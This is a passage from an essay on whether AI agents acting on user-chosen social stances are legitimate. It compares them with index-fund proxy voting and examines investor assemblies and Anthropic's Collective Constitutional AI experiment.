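Supporters of user choice would say that a provider has no business overruling its users in the first place. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A provider has no standing to impose its view on a contested public question.
2. An agent acts for its user.
3. People may authorise an agent to act on their own views.
4. A stance that the user has chosen is therefore legitimate.

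All the premises are plausible, but each holds only up to a point, and the conclusion goes further than they do.

### The provider's standing

Fisch and Schwartz made the same complaint about fund managers. One reply is that a provider sells a product, which can reflect a point of view, while a fund manager casts votes attached to other people's money. A vegetarian restaurant doesn't need its customers' permission to leave out meat, and a small firm can sell a "green shopping assistant" to people who want one.

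The reply gets weaker as the firm gets bigger and its customers have fewer alternatives. In *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy*, Hart, Landemore and Zingales (2026) report that BlackRock and Vanguard quickly joined State Street's campaign for women on company boards, and that 495 American companies then added at least one female director. They compare this to the effect of a government rule. Most savers couldn't easily have left in protest, because they hold index funds through workplace retirement plans with few other options. A dominant AI provider whose agents all favoured one kind of supplier might have a similar effect, and a worker whose employer picks the agent can't leave either. People who choose their own agent can switch more easily, so they have less reason to object.

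A provider might also say that it takes no view and only tries to be helpful, much as fund managers have said that they only maximise returns. Hart and colleagues use voting records to dispute the fund managers' claim. On a hundred environmental and social resolutions at very large American companies between 2021 and 2023, the three big index managers all voted the same way only 31 percent of the time. BlackRock supported 73 percent of the resolutions on civil rights and racial equity, and Vanguard opposed every one. Random errors in estimating returns would probably not produce such a consistent difference, so the managers' values must have influenced their votes.

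The philosopher Seth Lazar would deny a provider standing even if its decisions were good. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) argues that anyone who governs others through software has to justify what they use the power for, how they use it and why they are the ones to hold it. He thinks the decisions of Facebook's Oversight Board often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but that the board "lacks authority to govern" because Facebook set it up unilaterally. In his view, authority has to come from the community subject to the power, through democratic procedures. If he is right, a provider can't earn standing by choosing wisely, whether it is picking a default stance or writing the menu of stances for users.

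### Acting for the user

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things an AI acting for someone might follow: the person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would ideally have, their interests, or their values. A social setting is an instruction. In the earlier example of the parent in hospital, the user's setting favoured the train, but their intention and interests favoured the flight, so an agent could have claimed to act for the user by choosing either one.

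An agent also deals with people other than its user. Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that neither aligning AI with human intentions nor telling it to be "helpful, honest and harmless" gives adequate guidance to systems that work in many domains with multiple parties. A lawyer acts for a client but may not lie to the court. Similarly, an agent can be loyal to its user and have duties to other people, and we can't work out those duties from its loyalty alone.

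### What a person can authorise

Consent authorises an agent by passing on a permission that the person already has. I may spend my money where I like, so I can let an agent spend it for me, but I can't authorise an agent to deceive a shopkeeper because I may not do that myself.

Agents have an advantage over funds on consent. Fund investors can choose a voting policy only because the manager offers one, but the money an agent spends and the letters it drafts belong to the user before any provider is involved.

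Consent requires an act of agreement, some knowledge of what one is agreeing to and a reasonable alternative. If uptake among users matched Vanguard's, nearly 98 percent would never have agreed to a stance. The case for consent is even weaker for a worker whose employer picked the setting.

Users who do choose a stance agree to a principle that somebody else then applies. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points to evidence from preference data (the comparisons between answers that developers use to train models) that the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial portion of cases. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) likens the people who make these comparisons to judges and argues that their discretion gets too little scrutiny. It warns of "alignment-washing", in which the process creates a false sense of ethical compliance. A user who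 picks "climate-conscious" has therefore authorised rather little of what the agent does, and much less than one who picks "pays up to $100 to avoid a tonne of emissions", which leaves less to interpret.

### People who did not consent

If a user freely chooses a setting they understand well and later complains about a resulting purchase, the provider can fairly answer, "You chose this." That answer doesn't justify the purchase to anyone else it harms. Hart and colleagues make a similar distinction for funds, between internal legitimacy, which concerns a fund's own investors, and external legitimacy, which concerns the wider public. The argument for user choice establishes at most the internal kind.

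The all-affected principle, one theory of what outsiders are owed, holds that people should be able to influence decisions that affect them. It is hard to apply because who is affected depends on what is decided, which depends on who takes part. Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, accepts an expansive reading that includes anyone a decision might possibly affect. Almost every purchase causes some emissions, so this reading seems to give everyone in the world a say in what each person buys.

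Goodin's later paper *Democratically Binding* (2011) helps to avoid this result by separating the range of democracy, meaning who has a vote, from its scope, meaning what they vote on. He thinks the range could ideally be unlimited, but the scope should have limits even in an ideal world. You could therefore hold that everyone affected by emissions should have a say in the rules about them, but that nobody else should have a vote on your coat.

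The principle also raises the question of how much each person's say should count, and Angell and Huseby discuss several answers in *The All Affected Principle*. One gives a person's vote more weight the more the decision affects their interests compared with other people's. Another, which they credit to Goodin and Tanasoca, gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like. If each person had ten votes for ten decisions, someone living beside a power station could use nine of them to vote on whether to close it.

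On a different theory, legitimacy depends on whether people who disagree could still accept the arrangement. In Lazar's summary of John Rawls's liberal principle of legitimacy, a state may coerce its citizens only in accordance with a constitution whose essentials they cannot reasonably reject. This doesn't require everyone's actual consent, but a majority vote isn't enough if the minority could reasonably reject the terms.

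Rawls was writing about the state and its laws, but Lazar argues that a provider also exercises power when it leaves a setting off its menu, even without the threat of legal punishment, because software can govern by fixing which options exist. The software's owner can also change those options quickly, cheaply and for each person separately, which is difficult with laws or physical barriers. In a 2022 essay, Gabriel argues on Rawlsian grounds that AI systems forming part of society's basic institutions must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. An agent that books restaurants probably isn't part of those institutions, but agents that most people used to apply for jobs or write to officials might be.

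### Shopping, negotiating and drafting

The table applies the three theories to three agents. The first buys cheap goods that cause high emissions, the second bargains with a freelance designer for the lowest fee, and the third drafts a user's comments on a proposed regulation.

| Agent | Consent | All-affected principle | Acceptability to people who disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | The user can authorise it, but the people its emissions harm have agreed to nothing | Those people should have a say in the limits on such purchases | They could accept free choice above a fair minimum standard |
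| Negotiating | The user authorises the bargaining, and the designer agrees to the fee | The designer has a say, but other designers whose fees fall do not | Both sides could accept hard bargaining with a ban on lies |
| Drafting | The user can authorise it and read the draft before sending it | Other people affected can write too, and an official decides | Opponents have the same freedom to write |

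A chosen stance is hardest to defend in shopping, even though shopping seems the most private of these activities. A letter to an official contributes to a procedure in which other people can take part and someone accountable decides, whereas a purchase takes effect without such a procedure. In the negotiation, the designer can refuse the fee, but this protects her only if the agent is honest and she can afford to turn down the work.

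The case for the drafting agent depends on the letter expressing the user's own view. If the agent argued for the provider's default stance, the user wouldn't have authorised the opinion, and the letter would mislead the official about how many people held it. Opponents could reasonably reject that arrangement even if they had the same agent.

### Three views of what choice achieves

Someone who thinks user choice resolves the problem of legitimacy could point to how liberal societies treat religion. They let people worship differently instead of voting on one faith for everyone, because no common answer is needed. If 60 percent of users want their agents to consider emissions and 40 percent don't, any single stance overrides some of them, but a setting lets each user's own view govern their agent. Low uptake matters less on this view, since the freedom to change religion is valuable even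 to people who never use it. This is a good argument where the choice mostly affects the user, but it is much weaker for emissions, which harm other people in a way that worship normally doesn't.

Hart and colleagues argue the opposite, that pass-through voting leaves the real power where it was. They argue that the power to set an agenda often matters more than the power to decide, and the asset manager still determines which policies investors can choose. Like Lund, they argue that investors who do choose a policy give power to proxy advisers. With AI agents, the power would lie with whoever set the default and whoever wrote the popular settings. Letting users choose could even make this power harder to challenge, since the provider could blame them.

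One can also accept that the power has only moved and still think the move worthwhile. Hart and colleagues treat legitimacy as a matter of degree. Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, observes that votes for everyone came very late in democratisation within countries, after steps such as limiting the sovereign's arbitrary rule and making the sovereign accountable. User choice could be a similar early step. A user who dislikes the default can switch immediately without persuading anyone else, and the provider's remaining decisions about menus and bounds are general enough for the provider to publish and others to dispute.

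For agents, this last view seems the most accurate, but only if the provider makes its decisions easy to dispute. The provider would have to publish the rule behind each setting, accept settings that other people write, and report how agents behave under them. A provider that offered three vaguely named settings and published nothing would fit Hart and colleagues' description better.

The philosophers don't fit neatly into these views. Gabriel argued in 2020 that the central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection. "Let users choose their own agent's stance" could be one of those principles, but people besides the users would have to endorse it. Gabriel and Keeling argue that AI should be aligned with the principles that suitable processes produce, which implies that a user's setting should operate within limits that other people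 also have reason to accept. Lazar is closest to Hart and colleagues, since a user's choice from a provider's menu doesn't explain what gave the provider the right to write it.

### Investor assemblies

A collective procedure might settle the default or the bounds if individual choice can't. For funds, Hart and colleagues propose an investor assembly, in which randomly chosen investors would meet each year to write voting guidelines on environmental, social and political issues. The proposal borrows from citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public study a question, hear from experts and make recommendations.

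The assembly would have 150 members. Each investor would get lottery tickets in proportion to their investment, but nobody could win more than one seat, and every member would have one vote. Organisers would adjust the sample to match the fund's investors on characteristics such as gender and, if they surveyed everyone first, on initial opinions. Members would meet for a weekend to choose at least two topics, spend a month studying material they had asked for, and meet for a second weekend to decide. Choosing the topics after the draw is meant to stop environmentalists, for example, from volunteering in large numbers for an assembly on the environment.

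Hart and colleagues imagine, for example, a guideline to support cuts in carbon dioxide emissions as long as they cost no more than $100 a ton. The fund would apply the guidelines to actual proposals, and next year's assembly could tighten them if it disliked the results. At first the assembly would only advise, so the fund could overrule it but would have to explain why in detail.

Hart and colleagues estimate the cost at about $1.1 million if both weekends are in person. Vanguard has $1.2 trillion in its funds that track the S&P 500, so an investor with $100,000 would pay roughly nine cents a year. The assembly would also largely avoid the problem of apathy, since only 150 people would need to study anything.

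A sample of 150 can get the majority wrong. If 49 percent of investors held a position, it would win a simple majority in the assembly more than a third of the time, assuming discussion changed no votes. Hart and colleagues therefore require 60 percent, which cuts the risk to less than 1 percent. They acknowledge that they set aside the opposite error, in which a position most investors support fails in the assembly. A position with 55 percent support among investors would reach the threshold only about one time in ten. When it fell short, the fund manager would presumably decide, as it does now.

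The lottery also gives wealthier investors more seats. In a large fund with nine $20,000 investors for every $1 million investor, as in the earlier example, the smaller investors would get only about 23 of the 150 seats. Hart and colleagues defend this as consistent with voting by shares, and admit that investors are richer and older than voters in general. They still expect an assembly to be more diverse, and closer to the voting public, than the experts who decide now.

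According to the Wheeler Institute's *Democratising Corporate Governance*, critics at a discussion of the proposal asked whether adding up shareholders' preferences amounts to justice. The panel accepted the limitation and said its aim was to improve shareholder democracy. People who own no shares would still have no say, however much a company's conduct affected them.

Some evidence suggests that the idea is practical. In early 2024, a Dutch pension fund brought 55 randomly drawn members to Utrecht for three days, and they approved 49 proposals on responsible investment for its board. In 2025, a panel of 56 Norwegians made 19 recommendations about their country's oil fund. These cases show that ordinary people can do the work, but not that people who weren't selected will accept the results. Ireland offers better evidence on acceptance, because voters approved same-sex marriage and legal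 abortion in referendums after randomly selected assemblies had considered both questions.

Fulay and colleagues present their AI representatives as an alternative to both pass-through voting and assemblies. Every investor's views would then count, but investors wouldn't hear one another's reasons.

### Collective Constitutional AI

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a sample of Americans to write principles for a language model. The experiment used a training method that teaches a model to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles, called a constitution. Anthropic normally wrote the list itself.

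The 1,002 participants were roughly representative of American adults by age, gender, income and region, except that the researchers screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, and moderators reduced these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and statements that training on principles couldn't implement. Participants cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each.

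Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the proportion of one group that agreed by the proportion of the other, and kept statements that scored about 0.723 or more. A statement that 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other agreed with would score 0.72 and narrowly miss the cutoff. If the first group were twice as large as the second, a statement that 95 percent of the first and 60 percent of the second agreed with would have the support of 83 percent of all participants but score only 0.57.

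*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. That is true in the sense that dissenters have to live with the result, but the filter requires far more than a majority and protects the smaller group. The drawback is that the constitution omits what people disagree about. The process rejected both a statement that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights and a statement that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Social settings exist for disagreements like this one, but the process gave no guidance on it.

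The final constitution had 75 principles. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution, but it put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
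| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |

The public model also showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Its harmlessness rating was 22 Elo points lower, which means the other model would win about 53 percent of comparisons. The difference is small but just reaches statistical significance, although the paper's abstract calls the two models equivalent.

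The experiment shows that public input can change a model without making it much worse, but not that the model did what the public asked, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether it followed the principles. *C3AI* (2025) makes the same criticism. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. One principle favours answers that follow the conversation "without filter", while another favours those that least promote harmful ideologies.

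Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov are more critical of constitutional AI in general. According to the MINT Lab's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, they argue that it does not give political legitimacy to morally controversial outputs, and that neither crowdsourcing nor training on human feedback does either. The two rejected statements support their argument, since the public process produced no principle on that question on which to base a controversial answer.

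### Who convenes and who is bound

In both procedures, the organisation whose power is in question convenes the participants. A fund manager would set up the investor assembly and could overrule it. Anthropic and its partner wrote the 21 statements that started the vote, moderated the rest, and set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's own. They give sensible technical reasons for this, and they published their data so that others could check the work. But Lazar's objection to the Oversight Board applies to both procedures, because a body that exists by a company's permission can't give the company authority that the company itself lacks.

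A provider could reduce the problem by letting someone else convene the assembly, such as a public body or a group of consumer organisations, and by promising in advance to publish its reasons if it departs from the result. An elected legislature could go further and adopt an assembly's recommendations as law. That would come closest to the authorisation Lazar asks for, though only within one country.

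The people bound by a decision may also differ greatly from those who took part in it. If a provider used the American constitution everywhere, users in India and Brazil would be bound by rules that 1,002 Americans helped to write. In a lottery for an assembly of AI users, one ticket per person would be easier to justify than tickets in proportion to spending, since users don't own the provider. The assembly would still exclude people who never use an agent but are affected by what agents do. Norway's panel is a better model in this respect because it drew on citizens, who all have an interest in the national fund.

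Hart and colleagues let investors opt out of the assembly and direct their own votes, which reduces the number of people bound against their will. At least initially, investors could opt out even after seeing the assembly's guidelines, so a Catholic investor who objected to a guideline on abortion could leave. The same design would suit an agent's default settings. An assembly would choose for users who make no choice, and everyone else would keep their own setting. The design wouldn't work for a minimum standard, because the users most likely to opt out would be the ones whose agents the standard was meant to restrain.
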